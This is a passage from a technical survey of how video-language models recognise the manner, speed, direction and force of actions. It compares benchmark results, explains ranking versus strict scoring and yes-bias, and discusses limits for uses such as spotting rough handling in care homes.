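Moltisanti and colleagues included a lookup-table baseline, which counts how often each adverb accompanied each verb in the training set and picks the more frequent of the two options without using the video. The results table gives antonym accuracy on the five datasets, as Hummel and colleagues report it. "Matrix" is the method of Doughty and colleagues, "regression" is the main version of the method that predicts δ, and "gated" is the method of Hummel and colleagues.

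| Dataset | Lookup table, no video | Matrix | Regression | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowTo100M Adverbs (the narrated videos) | 78.6% | 79.6% | 79.9% | 81.7% |
| Adverbs in Recipes | 85.4% | 85.7% | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| ActivityNet Adverbs | 74.5% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| MSR-VTT Adverbs | 72.3% | 73.1% | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| VATEX Adverbs | 75.2% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 81.7% |

These results make the original 80.8% look much less impressive. On the narrated videos, the matrix method beats the lookup table by one percentage point, which is three or four clips. The regression method does worse than the lookup table on two datasets, including the one its inventors built. Only the gated method beats it on every dataset, by 2.0 to 6.5 points. Even those margins may be slightly too large, because both papers report each score from the training epoch where it was best, and a lookup table has no epochs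 to choose from.

The lookup table does well because some adverbs are far more common than their opposites and because the verb helps predict the adverb. The first reason matters more in Adverbs in Recipes, where always choosing the more common adverb, without knowing the verb, gets 83.5%. A care-home system that labels every turn "gentle" has the same problem, which balanced accuracy would reveal. In the narrated videos, most of the information about the adverb comes from the verb. The same strategy gets only 56.0% there, but knowing the verb raises this to 78.6%.

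Moltisanti and colleagues also tested the networks without supplying the verb. On the narrated videos, the matrix method's score fell from 79.6% to 60.1%, and regression's fell from 79.9% to 72.4%. The regression score is still well above the 56.0% available from adverb frequencies alone, so the network must have used the video. But it may have used the video only to recognise the action, then picked the usual adverb for that action.

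### Pairs that were not in training

Doughty and Snoek devised a better test, which removes the lookup table's advantage. They split the VATEX pairs so that the training set contained every verb and every adverb, but not every combination. A model might train on "grate finely" and "chop quickly", then be tested on "chop finely" without having seen either "chop finely" or "chop coarsely". If it has learned what "finely" looks like, it should still recognise the adverb.

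Adverb recognition mostly doesn't carry over to action-adverb pairs missing from training. The matrix method scored 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and adding pseudo-labels raised this to 56.1%. When the researchers also supplied adverb labels for the extra clips, so that training covered the missing pairs, accuracy was 65.1%. The lack of those pairs therefore explains a good part of the failure, though even 65.1% isn't high.

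Hummel and colleagues repeated the test on the VATEX clips that were still online and added two more datasets:

| Method | VATEX | ActivityNet | MSR-VTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with no adverb training | 54.5% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Matrix with pseudo-labels | 53.8% | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| Regression | 54.9% | 53.9% | 59.0% |
| Gated | 61.7% | 58.4% | 61.0% |

On VATEX, the gated method's accuracy drops from 81.7% on the ordinary test to 61.7% on the test with new pairs. This gap is large, but the two tests use different clips, so it doesn't show exactly how much new pairs reduce accuracy. A model that always classified 23% of clips correctly and guessed on the rest with 50% accuracy would also score about 61.7%. The MSR-VTT differences may be noise, since that test has only 454 clips and a sampling error of about 4.5 points either way.

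Scores above 50% here don't prove that a model recognised the manner from the movement. A network that has learned that mincing usually goes with "finely" can predict the same for chopping, because the two verbs lie close together in the word embedding. The choice of word embeddings alone can also affect the score. When Hummel and colleagues switched to OpenAI's, accuracy rose to 63.3% on VATEX but fell on the other two datasets.

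CLIP's 54.5% is weak evidence about video-language models in general, because CLIP is an image encoder. The researchers averaged its output over frames sampled once per second, which discards the order of events.

### A general model trained only on text

Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval*, start from a general video-language model, the seven-billion-parameter Tarsier 2. They give it 16 frames of a clip and the verb, and ask it to summarise the action in one word. They then take the model's internal numbers at the point where the word would appear, rather than the word itself. They do the same for two sentences of the form "The action walk is performed slowly", one for each candidate adverb, and choose the sentence whose numbers are closer to the clip's.

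Used this way without further training, Tarsier 2 scored 57.4% on VATEX and 56.6% on MSR-VTT. Bagad and Zisserman then trained its language part on 20,000 sets of three sentences, without any video. Each set has a starting sentence, one that matches it and one that resembles it but conflicts with it. In one set, the starting sentence is "The mechanic closes the tool box", the match is "The mechanic closes the box" and the conflicting sentence is "The mechanic opens the tool box". Some sets cover opposite actions, negation or edits to a description, but the researchers made none specifically for adverbs. After less than an hour of training, accuracy rose to 74.8% on VATEX and 76.8% on MSR-VTT.

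The specialised models in their comparison had reached at most 67.5% and 70.5%, despite training on adverb labels. (The VATEX figure comes from a model that had only a fifth of the labels. With all of them, Doughty and Snoek reached 73.9%, so the general model's lead there is about one point.)

The visual encoder stayed frozen and the new training contained no video, so any visual evidence for "slowly" must already have been in the encoder's output. This suggests that the untrained model scored 57.4% because it failed to connect that evidence with the right words.

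But better guessing from the verb could also explain some of the gain. The verb appears in both the prompt and the candidate sentences, and a language model's training text includes many descriptions of how people usually walk or sneeze. The adverb results don't include a run without the video, which would show how much of the gain comes from such guessing. Bagad and Zisserman used the ordinary test clips, so their 74.8% isn't comparable with the 61.7% on unseen pairs.

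### What a still frame gives away

There is good evidence that trained models recognise adverbs describing an action's outcome, such as "finely", from still pictures. Doughty and colleagues compared versions of their model that received only the picture or only optical flow. The picture-only version was much better at recognising "finely". Adding optical flow to the picture helped with "quickly" and "slowly".

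In an even more telling comparison, run for a different purpose, Hummel and colleagues replaced their video features, which capture movement within each second, with CLIP features from single frames a second apart. Antonym accuracy on the ordinary tests rose from 81.7% to 83.7% on VATEX and from 77.1% to 78.1% on ActivityNet, and fell only from 78.6% to 78.4% on MSR-VTT. Their attention step takes a weighted average of the frames, so by its formula the order of the frames makes no difference. Unordered stills a second apart give a model very little information about speed or smoothness, but it can still use the setting, the posture, the result and the verb. The video features did better in the reverse task, finding clips that match a given adverb, with a mean average precision on VATEX of 0.290 against 0.247 for CLIP.

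There is some evidence to the contrary. When Doughty and Snoek trained on 5% of the VATEX labels, optical flow alone scored 64.5%, slightly above the 63.7% for pictures alone. Flow was also better for distinguishing "gently" from "firmly". This result is the most direct hint in these studies that a trained network can learn something about force from movement, although it concerns only one pair of adverbs, and a flow map also shows the outline of whatever is moving. Pictures were more useful for distinguishing "carefully" from "carelessly", perhaps because the network recognised scenes where captioners tend to write "carefully", such as someone handling a delicate object.

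The choice of labels limits all these models. Of the three adverb pairs in the narrated videos, one concerns speed and two concern the visible outcome. Moltisanti and colleagues open their paper with the example of a robot that must grasp fragile things gently, but they dropped "carefully" from their dataset as too generic. The captioned datasets have more varied labels, but these include places, directions and "sneeze loudly", which a network without sound can only guess.

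VATEX Adverbs contains "gently", but its opposite there is "firmly". A carer may need to hold a patient firmly to turn them safely, and can do so without being rough. A model could label every "gently" and "firmly" clip correctly and still be unable to tell proper handling from abuse.

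## Testing general models with captions that differ only in manner

The trained adverb recognisers usually received the verb and only had to choose between two opposite adverbs. Video-language models answer in text, so researchers can test them with less guidance. They show the model a clip and a sentence and ask whether the sentence is true. Some sentences are contrast captions, which are false descriptions that differ from a true one in a single respect. A model that accepts a contrast caption has probably missed the difference, or has detected it and still answered yes.

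Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier generation of models with contrast captions in *VILMA*. They also set an easier question about each clip, and their combined score counted a correct answer only if the model had passed that question too. None of their five tests covered manner, but one result is a warning for anyone building a test that does. On film clips where the false caption changed who did something or what they did, a language model that never saw the video preferred the true caption 71% of the time, while all but one of the video models scored between 36% and 57%. Kesen and colleagues attributed this partly to false captions that sounded unnatural.

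*VELOCITI* (Saravanan, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the same collection of film clips for seven new tests. One of them, the Action Manner test, changes only how someone does something.

### From film clips to true and false captions

The clips last ten seconds and come from a dataset called VidSitu. Its annotators divided each clip into five two-second events and labelled each event with the main action, who does it, to whom, with what, where, why and sometimes how. One example has the action "walk", the walker "man in suit", the direction "into room", the manner "slowly" and the scene "Warehouse". A language model, Llama 3, turns these labels into a sentence about a man in a suit walking slowly into a room in a warehouse.

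To make the contrast caption, the language model replaces the manner entry with a contradictory but plausible one and rewrites the sentence. In one clip, a man in a blue shirt pushes another man back "angrily". In the false caption, he "gently pushes" him.

People then watched the clips and kept only the pairs in which the first caption was true and the second was false, leaving 458 pairs from 378 clips. This check matters because language models are unreliable at writing false captions. When people reviewed a sample of machine-written captions for *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (2025), they agreed with 97.5% of the "true" labels but only 78% of the "false" ones.

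Each caption describes one short event, but the model receives the whole clip, so it has to locate the event, such as a push, before it can determine how hard or angry the push was.

### Ranking and strict scoring

A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Saravanan and colleagues take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer and ignore the rest:

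entailment score = p(yes) ÷ (p(yes) + p(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.35 and "no" 0.15, the score is 0.7. Above 0.5, the model's answer is yes.

They explain the two ways of marking with a clip of a red traffic light. Suppose the caption "The traffic light is red" scores 0.7 and "The traffic light is green" scores 0.6. Under ranking, the model is correct because the true caption scores higher. But the model would still answer yes if asked whether the light was green.

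Strict scoring catches this mistake by requiring the model to give the true caption a score above 0.5 and, in a separate query, the false one a score below 0.5. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time under ranking and 25% under strict scoring. Strict scoring also works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available, since it needs only their answers.

Scores on the manner test depend heavily on the scoring method. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, gets 81.2% under ranking and 29.3% under strict scoring.

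Saravanan and colleagues tested the commercial models and people on a sample of 150 pairs. The same LLaVA model gets 32.7% on this sample. The table gives the results for the sample. Its last column comes from a separate multiple-choice test that showed the model both captions together, once in each order.

| | Accepts the true caption | Rejects the false one, having accepted the true one | Strict score | Multiple choice, right in both orders |
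|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.3% | 22.7% | 21.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 86.7% | 27.7% | 24.0% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 82.0% | 39.8% | 32.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 64.3% | 42.0% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.6% | 54.7% | 43.5% | not given |
| People | not given | not given | 89.9% | not given |

With 150 pairs, sampling error is about plus or minus eight points, so the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro is within the error. Both did better when the language model had replaced the action instead of the manner, with GPT-4o scoring 55.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 52.3%. Those pairs use similar clips and the same kind of rewriting, so this is some evidence that manner is harder for these models than action.

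The human score comes from three volunteers, who could replay each clip. It is the lowest human score on any of the seven tests, even though the checkers had already removed the pairs they thought were wrong.

### Saying yes to both captions

The strict score is the product of the table's first two columns, so those columns show how each model fails. On the full set of 458 pairs, LLaVA-OneVision-72B accepted 78% of the true captions, but in 49% of all pairs it accepted both captions.

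Its 81.2% under ranking means that it often scored the true caption higher in those pairs. The model passed ranking but failed strict scoring on about 52% of all pairs. It rejected both captions in at most 22% of pairs, because it rejected only 22% of the true captions. So in at least 30% of all pairs, it scored the true caption higher but still said yes to both.

The angry push is one of them. The model gave the true caption, with "angrily", a score of 0.969 and the false one, with "gently", 0.721. It ranked the two correctly, but a care home that asked whether the push was gentle would still have received a yes.

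Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, offer a way to analyse such pairs. They studied captions with events in the wrong order, but their method works for any pair of true and false captions. They score each caption by the logarithm of p(yes) ÷ p(no), which is positive when the model's answer is yes. The midpoint of the two scores measures how readily the model says yes about the clip regardless of caption, and the gap between them measures how strongly it prefers the true caption.

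Here is that calculation for the push and for another pair published in the supplement to *VELOCITI*, in which a mother and child walk away from a car "together" or "separately":

| | True caption | False caption | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes angrily / gently | 3.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Walk away together / separately | 1.1 | −2.0 | −0.4 | 3.0 |

The gaps are similar, so LLaVA-OneVision-72B separates the captions about equally well in both clips. It passes the mother-and-child clip but fails the push clip because its midpoint for the push is much higher.

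Raising the threshold for a yes would correct the model's answer on the push, but the new threshold would have to lie between 0.721 and 0.743 on the original scale to get both clips right. Above that range, the model would reject the true caption about the mother and child. Choi and colleagues tested event order on Qwen3-VL-8B and found that midpoints varied from video to video about twice as much as gaps did. If scores for manner captions vary the same way, no single threshold will fix the problem.

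Yes-bias also lowers the score a model would get by guessing. A model that ignored the captions and said yes with probability p would score p × (1 − p) under strict scoring, which reaches the official chance level of 25% only when p is one half. Gemini 1.5 Flash said yes to roughly 86% of the manner captions. Guessing at that rate would score about 12%, so its 21.6% is better than guessing with the same bias, though still below the official chance level.

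GPT-4o has nearly the opposite problem. It rejected about 35% of the true manner captions and accepted both captions in only 23% of pairs. Even on a control test, where the false caption came from an unrelated video, it accepted just 63% of the true captions. Part of its low manner score therefore comes from a general tendency to reject captions.

*VaPR* (2025) describes image models that favoured yes on paired questions but said no more often than yes after training on preferred and rejected answers. Such a shift is a reason to publish the yes-rate alongside the score. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures yes-bias mainly as the share of yes answers minus the share of questions for which yes is correct.

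The wording of the question may have made the bias worse. The prompt in the supplement to *VELOCITI* introduces each caption with "Here is a caption that describes the video", which is false for half of them, then asks whether the video entails the caption. The human volunteers got more neutral instructions, which also said that the caption should be accurate.

A longer prompt replaced that introduction with instructions to check a list of details, including manner, and to reason step by step. LLaVA-OneVision-72B's score fell from 32.7% to 28.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 43.5% to 46.8%, differences that could easily be chance. The instruction to attend to manner therefore didn't clearly help, although the prompt also included an instruction to say no if a detail couldn't be verified, which may have led the models to reject some true captions.

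### Why multiple choice gives higher scores

In the multiple-choice version, the model is given both captions, labelled A and B, and picks the better one. Many models favour one letter. On the manner pairs, the smaller LLaVA-OneVision model (seven billion parameters) was right 68 percentage points more often when the true caption was B than when it was A. A test that always put the true caption second would have made this model look excellent at recognising manner.

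Asking twice with the captions in opposite orders, and requiring both answers to be right, controls for this bias. Chance is then 25%, the same as under strict scoring. GPT-4o scores 74.1% this way and 42.0% under strict scoring, while Qwen2-VL-72B scores 74.0% and 24.0%.

The most likely reason is that the second caption makes clear what to look for. When one caption contains "angrily" and the other "gently", the model can focus on the push and ignore the shirt and the jacket. A developer could use this by always asking "gently or roughly?", in both orders, instead of "was it gentle?". That only works for qualities someone has thought of in advance, and the developer would still have to handle footage where neither word applies.

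Multiple choice can also let a model answer without using the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) gives the example of a question about which item is not in a makeup bag. The options are a freckle pen, a sponge, lip balm and a sleep mask, and the mask is the odd one out whatever the video shows.

### How much the controls rule out

To check that their test needs the video, Saravanan and colleagues ran LLaVA-OneVision-72B without it, and the model's strict score on manner fell to 3.3%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because strict scoring marks a model wrong whenever it gives both captions the same answer. A model without the video may well do that even if the wording reveals which caption is false.

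VERA, a language model that rates how plausible a sentence is, provides a better check on the wording. Under ranking, it rated the true manner caption higher 58.3% of the time. With 458 pairs, that is more than chance would produce, so the wording does give slight clues to the right caption, but they can't explain an 81.2% score by themselves.

The seven-billion-parameter LLaVA model's manner score fell from 30.6% with the usual one frame per second to 13.4% with a single frame chosen at random. But each caption concerns an event of about two seconds in a ten-second clip, so a random frame misses the event roughly four times in five. The lower score therefore shows that the model needs to see the right moment, but not that it follows the movement during that moment.

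One result suggests that models can learn much of this skill from still images. An earlier version of the smaller LLaVA-OneVision model, trained only on single images, scored 21.4% on manner when given the frames of the video.

Faster frame sampling might help, but the published figures appear to contain a mistake. At eight frames a second, the smaller LLaVA model's manner score rose from 30.6% to 38.3%. The supplement to *VELOCITI* reports that the larger model's score fell from 40.7% to 29.3%, and suggests that 80 frames may be too many for it. But the main paper gives 29.3% as the larger model's score at one frame a second, and its one-frame scores on the other six tests also match the supplement's eight-frame scores. The supplement's two rows are probably swapped, in which case more frames helped both models.

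### What the test counts as manner

The Action Manner test covers adverbs, emotions and facial expressions, but Saravanan and colleagues report a single score for all of them. Readers couldn't tell from that score if a model did well on angry faces but very badly at judging force.

They print four manner pairs as examples. Besides the push and the mother and child, one has a man spinning "on one leg" or "with both feet", and another has a woman picking up a bag with her left hand or with both hands. A single well-chosen frame would be enough to tell the captions apart in three of the four pairs. LLaVA-OneVision-72B failed to see the hands correctly in the bag pair, rather than the movement, even under ranking. It scored "both hands" at 0.888 and the true "left hand" at 0.647.

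"Angrily" describes a mood and "gently" a degree of force, so they are not true opposites, and a model could choose correctly from the man's face without detecting how hard he pushed. Film actors' moods also tend to be easier to read than those of, say, a tired carer on a night shift.

The instructions for writing the false captions may have contributed to this mixture. The prompt for replacing an action required the new caption to be "visually distinguishable" from the original scene, but the prompt for replacing manner did not. The first worked example in the manner prompt changes "breathing heavily" to "whistling", which a model that receives only frames would have to judge from someone's lips. The human check should have removed the worst cases, but it couldn't make the remaining pairs test movement.

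### Newer models

All the models in the table date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published strict manner scores for their successors. Choi and colleagues ran more recent open models on *VELOCITI*, but they combined the tests that don't concern event order into one figure. This figure is the probability, as a percentage, that a model scores a randomly chosen true caption higher than a randomly chosen false one, usually from a different clip. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.6, where 50 is chance. Training it to judge event order raised its score on order but slightly lowered the combined figure, to 79.9. This result gives no reason to expect that better judgement of order would improve judgement of manner.

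The closest newer test is *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has a small section on force and changes the video as well as the words. In the paper's example, a man opens a door gently in one video and forcefully in the other, with the same people, props and camera angle. The researchers ask the same two questions about each video, and the correct answers switch between the videos. A model gets credit only if all four answers are right, so random guessing scores 6.3%, and a model that always says yes scores zero.

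This design removes many of the cues a model could use in the film clips. Across the whole test, which mostly covers other things such as order and direction, GPT-5 scored 46.3% and people scored 98.2%. GPT-5's score fell to 4.5% with a single frame and 3.0% with the frames shuffled.

On force, Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.0%, GPT-5 16.7%, the open model Molmo2-8B 11.1% and Qwen3-VL-235B 5.6%. The published percentages imply that the force section has only 18 pairs of videos, so the models got nine, three, two and one right, respectively. Guessing would get three or more pairs right about one time in ten, but it would almost never get nine, so Gemini 3 Pro must have picked up something that differs between gentle and forceful actions.

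The models may have been detecting speed. They received one frame a second, and a gently opened door will usually be moving in more of those frames than one flung open. Li, Zhao and colleagues define force by its visible effects, such as acceleration, impact and deformation, so their test would not cover a hard grip with no visible effect.

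## Testing speed, order and direction of movement

Speed, order and direction are easier to test than force, because researchers can play an existing clip faster, backwards or in mirror image while the people, props and lighting stay the same. They can't edit a gentle push into a rough one, so a test of force needs new footage. Manner involves more than these three features, but "slowly", "jerkily" and "in a zigzag" all depend on them. A model that can't perceive them is unlikely to recognise rough handling from the movement.

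### Three widely used benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 shaped later work. TempCompass has questions about speed, direction and the order of events. TemporalBench covers fine details of how events unfold, and MotionBench covers small movements, including their order and how often they repeat. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested open models on all three under the same conditions, with 32 frames per video. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

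| Model | TempCompass | TemporalBench | MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.6 | 70.8 | 62.9 |
| PLM-8B | 70.9 | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| Molmo2-8B | 72.1 | 70.8 | 61.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.0 | 72.1 | 58.1 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 69.3 | 70.5 | 57.8 |
| V-JEPA-LM, 4B version | 79.9 | 75.7 | 59.1 |

A score of 71% on TemporalBench isn't impressive, because chance is 50%. V-JEPA-LM, the researchers' own model, leads on the first two benchmarks with half the parameters, but not on MotionBench. All of these models are small, and larger commercial ones may do better.

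A total score can hide big differences between kinds of question. *KPM-Bench* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the MotionBench score of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model correctly answered 66.7% of the questions about objects involved in a movement, but only 36.2% on the order of actions and 33.1% on the number of repetitions. A single frame often shows which object someone is using, but it can't show order or repetition.

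Some questions that look temporal don't require a sense of time. Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) report in *Which Way Does Time Flow?* that *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) shuffled or reversed the frames in standard temporal benchmarks, and that strong models lost little or no accuracy. The models could apparently answer from the scene. A better test uses questions whose answers change when only the timing changes.

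### Playing the video backwards

Reversing a clip changes only the order of its frames. Matta and colleagues showed a model 212 three-second clips of everyday events, such as people walking, things falling and hands dividing material, each played both forwards and backwards. The model had to classify the direction of each clip. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published accuracies and F1 scores (a measure that combines misses and false alarms).

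| | All clips | Forward clips | Reversed clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.2% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best setting | 61.1% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% | 96% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.5% | 68% | 31% |

GPT-5 answered "forward" for almost every video. With 424 videos, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so its overall score is only just above chance.

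People also tend to answer "forward". In the psychological study that supplied the clips, ten viewers misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones. Matta and colleagues then dropped repetitive movements, which often look natural in both directions, and kept only clips on which viewers largely agreed. This makes the answer key more reliable but also raises the human score. The gap between people and models would probably be smaller on unselected footage.

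Frame sampling doesn't explain the models' failure. GPT-4.1 scored 57.3% at two frames a second and 60.6% at 30, which was every frame. *Time Blindness* reports a similar result for its videos of moving specks. People's accuracy rose from zero at one frame a second to more than 95% at 20 to 30, while four models, including GPT-4o, stayed at zero at every frame rate.

Training can help at least some models spot reversed video. Matta and colleagues trained two Qwen models on up to 5,000 forward and reversed examples, and both stayed at about 50%. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, with two billion parameters and a different video encoder, on the same kind of question, and it scored 95.9% on clips it hadn't seen. The two studies used different clips, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

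Spotting a reversal is easier than using direction to answer other questions. Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could answer ordinary benchmark questions correctly for both the original video and a reversed copy. Their four-billion-parameter model got both right 47.7% of the time, while other open models of that size did so at most 35.4% of the time.

As a test of manner, reversing a video checks only the order of events. A jerky movement is just as jerky backwards and follows the same path at the same speeds. A model could therefore detect every reversal and still miss that a carer had yanked someone's arm.

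### Changing only the speed

Playing the same footage at another speed is the cleanest control for speed. The hands, objects and path don't change, so a model can't infer the speed from a nurse's uniform or a familiar verb. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) describes earlier researchers who trained vision networks to sort such clips into slow, normal and fast, mainly to make the networks better at other video tasks.

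Kim and colleagues used the idea to write questions for video-language models. In one type, the model sees two copies of a clip together. One copy covers more of the original in the same time, so its movement looks faster, and the model has to compare the speeds. In another type, the model has to say whether the playback speeds up, slows down or stays steady. Other questions test direction with reversed or mirrored clips, or use still footage with added camera movements.

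The final test had 3,294 questions in six sets, each of which changed one thing from the researchers' own training data, such as how much faster one copy played than the other. Chance was 33%. The open models averaged between 43.5% and 55.5%, with Qwen3-VL-8B highest, while the V-JEPA-LM models averaged between 94.5% and 96.3%. The four-billion-parameter V-JEPA-LM scored 97.2% when one copy played 1.6 times as fast as the other, a ratio absent from training. Its average over the six sets fell to 37.6% when the researchers replaced each video with its middle frame, so it wasn't answering from a single picture.

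This comparison favored the V-JEPA-LM models, which had been trained on the same kinds of question in the same wording. A further test played the clip twice in a row at different speeds, a format their training had not used for speed questions. They still scored between 92.5% and 99.2%, while the open models scored between 19.4% and 51.9%.

Another test used speed questions that other people had written about ordinary footage. Partway through training, a two-billion-parameter model scored 32.4% on these questions when trained without the edited clips and 65.3% when trained with them. Comparing speeds in edited clips is close to solved for models trained to do it. The same training brings a large gain on ordinary footage but leaves many errors, and the general open models do badly on both.

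Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about what the model had perceived, because the faster copy also gets further through the action. A model could answer by comparing the first and last frames of each copy, without following the movement between them. Most of the speed questions supply something to compare with, whereas someone watching a single turn in a care home has to know how fast such turns usually go.

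Re-timed clips also lack much of what distinguishes a fast movement from a slow one in real life. A carer who turns a patient twice as fast has to push harder, and the patient's head may lag further behind the shoulders. Speeding up film of a gentle turn doesn't add that lag, so the method isolates speed well but can't show whether a model would recognise force.

### Direction, paths and turns

Newer models still struggle with direction. *NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on 1,307 items based on motion-capture recordings rendered as video. The items cover which body parts move, which direction the body travels and what the action is.

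Three experts had to accept every item unanimously. The researchers had first given three experts 150 questions from an older benchmark, HumanMotionQA, and the experts averaged 52.9%, less than the 57.8% that a specialised model had scored. A model's score means very little when experts can't recover the official answers, so the researchers had good reason to require unanimity.

Some items have four options, and the model has to select every correct one. The main score measures overlap:

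score = options in both the model's answer and the key ÷ options in either

If A and C are correct and the model selects A and B, it scores one third. The commercial models scored 73.8 out of 100 on body parts but only 50.7 on direction. The open models scored 48.8 on body parts and 42.5 on direction.

Even 42.5 may overstate the open models' ability, because this measure gives partial credit even when a model selects too many options. One of them, InternVL3.5-14B, often over-selected. It chose exactly the right set only 3.8% of the time, yet its overlap score across all three topics was 38.0.

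The other tasks were describing a clip and correcting a mistake in a caption. Gemini-3.1-Flash had the highest average across all three tasks, at 58.4, followed by Qwen3.6-Plus at 54.9. Qwen3.6-Plus had drafted the questions, which may have helped it. GPT-5.4-mini scored 42.3, behind the open Qwen3.5-27B at 49.8. The Gemini and GPT models are the light versions in their families, so these results don't show what the strongest models can do.

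*NextMotionQA* uses speed and manner only to sort clips by difficulty. A clip counts as hard if it has three or more action labels, or if its description mentions a detail such as direction, speed or manner. The commercial models' overlap score fell from 73.3 on easy clips to 59.9 on hard ones. But the hard group mixes long sequences with these kinds of detail, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from manner.

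Gera, Sardari and colleagues (2026), in *HumanMoveVQA*, tested whether models can follow a person's path and turns. Their 10,203 questions include how often someone changed direction, which way they mostly moved and how far they ended up from where they started. The number of options varies, so the researchers adjusted each accuracy for chance:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (100 − chance) × 100

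Gemini-3-Flash correctly answered 80.4% of yes-or-no questions about whether a movement occurred. Guessing would get 50%, so its score adjusted for chance is 60.8. Its average score across seven kinds of question was 16.3 on the set with the longest and most varied movements, compared with 78.7 for people on a subset of the questions. Without the video it scored 8.5, so about half of its score may come from the wording of the questions. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 12.8 to 37.9 after training on similar questions. The test set has only 11 videos, so one unusual recording could noticeably change the results.

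Some of the questions ask whether a movement was slow or fast. Their group also includes questions about which event came first, so its scores don't measure the perception of speed alone. Gemini-3-Flash answered 43.6% of the group's questions correctly, compared with 95% for people and 25% for guessing. None of the question types covers force or smoothness.

### Comparing two performances

*MotionHalluc* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can compare two performances of the same exercise, as a physiotherapist or sports coach often has to. It contains 1,540 questions built from 553 pairs of videos. In the direction test, the model sees two videos and an instruction such as "bend your legs", and must say whether following the instruction would make the first performance more like the second. The researchers then swap the videos, which makes the instruction wrong.

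The table shows how often each model accepted the instruction.

| Model | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 91.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 90.1% | 61.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73.1% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2% | 51.6% |

LLaVA-OneVision accepted nearly every instruction, the same yes-bias models showed when judging manner captions one at a time. The two commercial models could partly tell right instructions from wrong ones, accepting the right ones about 30 percentage points more often. But they still accepted 60% of the wrong ones, which would make them no use as coaches.

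The models did better when choosing between two instructions. Gemini-3-Flash was right 83.5% of the time and Qwen3.5-Plus 81.7% (chance was 50%). These results are among the best for general models in this area, and suggest that these models can often tell which joint differs and how.

In the timing test, models had to pick which of three clips showed the same phase of the exercise as a fourth. Chance was 33%. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 68.0%, and Gemini-3-Flash scored only 53.1%.

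When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash joint angles and distances measured from the videos, its average score on the direction test rose from 65.1% to 82.7%. The model could use these measurements when it was given them, so its main problem was probably getting them from the video itself.

The benchmark mainly covers body position. Instructions about bending a leg describe a pose, and the phase of an exercise is often visible in one frame. If two people moved through the same poses, one smoothly and the other jerkily, the correct answers to these questions would be the same for both.

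### Movements that never happened

A model's answer may reflect what usually happens instead of what the video shows. In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with seven or eight billion parameters for this tendency. In one test, they cut clips before the expected ending, such as a dive before the diver reaches the water, and asked whether the ending took place. They paired opposite questions and counted a pair only if the model answered both correctly. The best model, Tarsier2-7B, got 29.1% of the pairs right, and InternVL3-8B got 5.5%.

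When the clip stopped a tenth of the way through the dive, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly recognised 80.4% of the time that the diver hadn't entered the water. Its accuracy fell to 27.6% when the clip stopped at three tenths and to 5.9% at halfway, where it almost always answered as if it had seen the splash.

The form of the question made a big difference. Tarsier2-7B failed most of the paired questions, but when asked to describe the cut clips, it added the missing ending in only 5.7% of its descriptions, compared with 36% to 67% for the other nine models. A care home using such a model might get a more accurate record by asking it to describe an event than by asking whether a particular thing happened.

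Familiar combinations of actions and objects also misled the models. Chen and colleagues measured how often each action occurs with each object in a large video collection, then asked Qwen3-VL-8B about actions that were absent from the clip. It correctly rejected 57.3% of the actions that were least typical for the object but only 22.9% of the most typical. These questions were about which action took place, but the same bias could affect descriptions of manner. For example, a model whose training data mostly showed gentle nurses might describe a rough one as gentle.

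*Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* (Loginova and Ortega Loguinova, 2025) tests whether models can distinguish finished actions from ongoing ones, using 3,739 four-option questions in English, Italian, Russian and Japanese. People scored 93.4%, while no model reached 50%. Some wrong options differ from the right one only in grammar, such as "opened the door" instead of "was opening the door", so the errors may come from language as well as vision. The models are older ones, such as GPT-4o, and the test concerns an action's result rather than how it was done.

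### Intensity and smoothness

Intensity is the feature in these benchmarks closest to force, and *KPM-Bench* covers it most directly. Lin and colleagues used software to estimate the position of 133 points on the body in each frame, then calculated how fast each point moved and how fast the joints turned. For example, a wrist that moves 3 cm between frames a thirtieth of a second apart is travelling at 0.9 metres a second.

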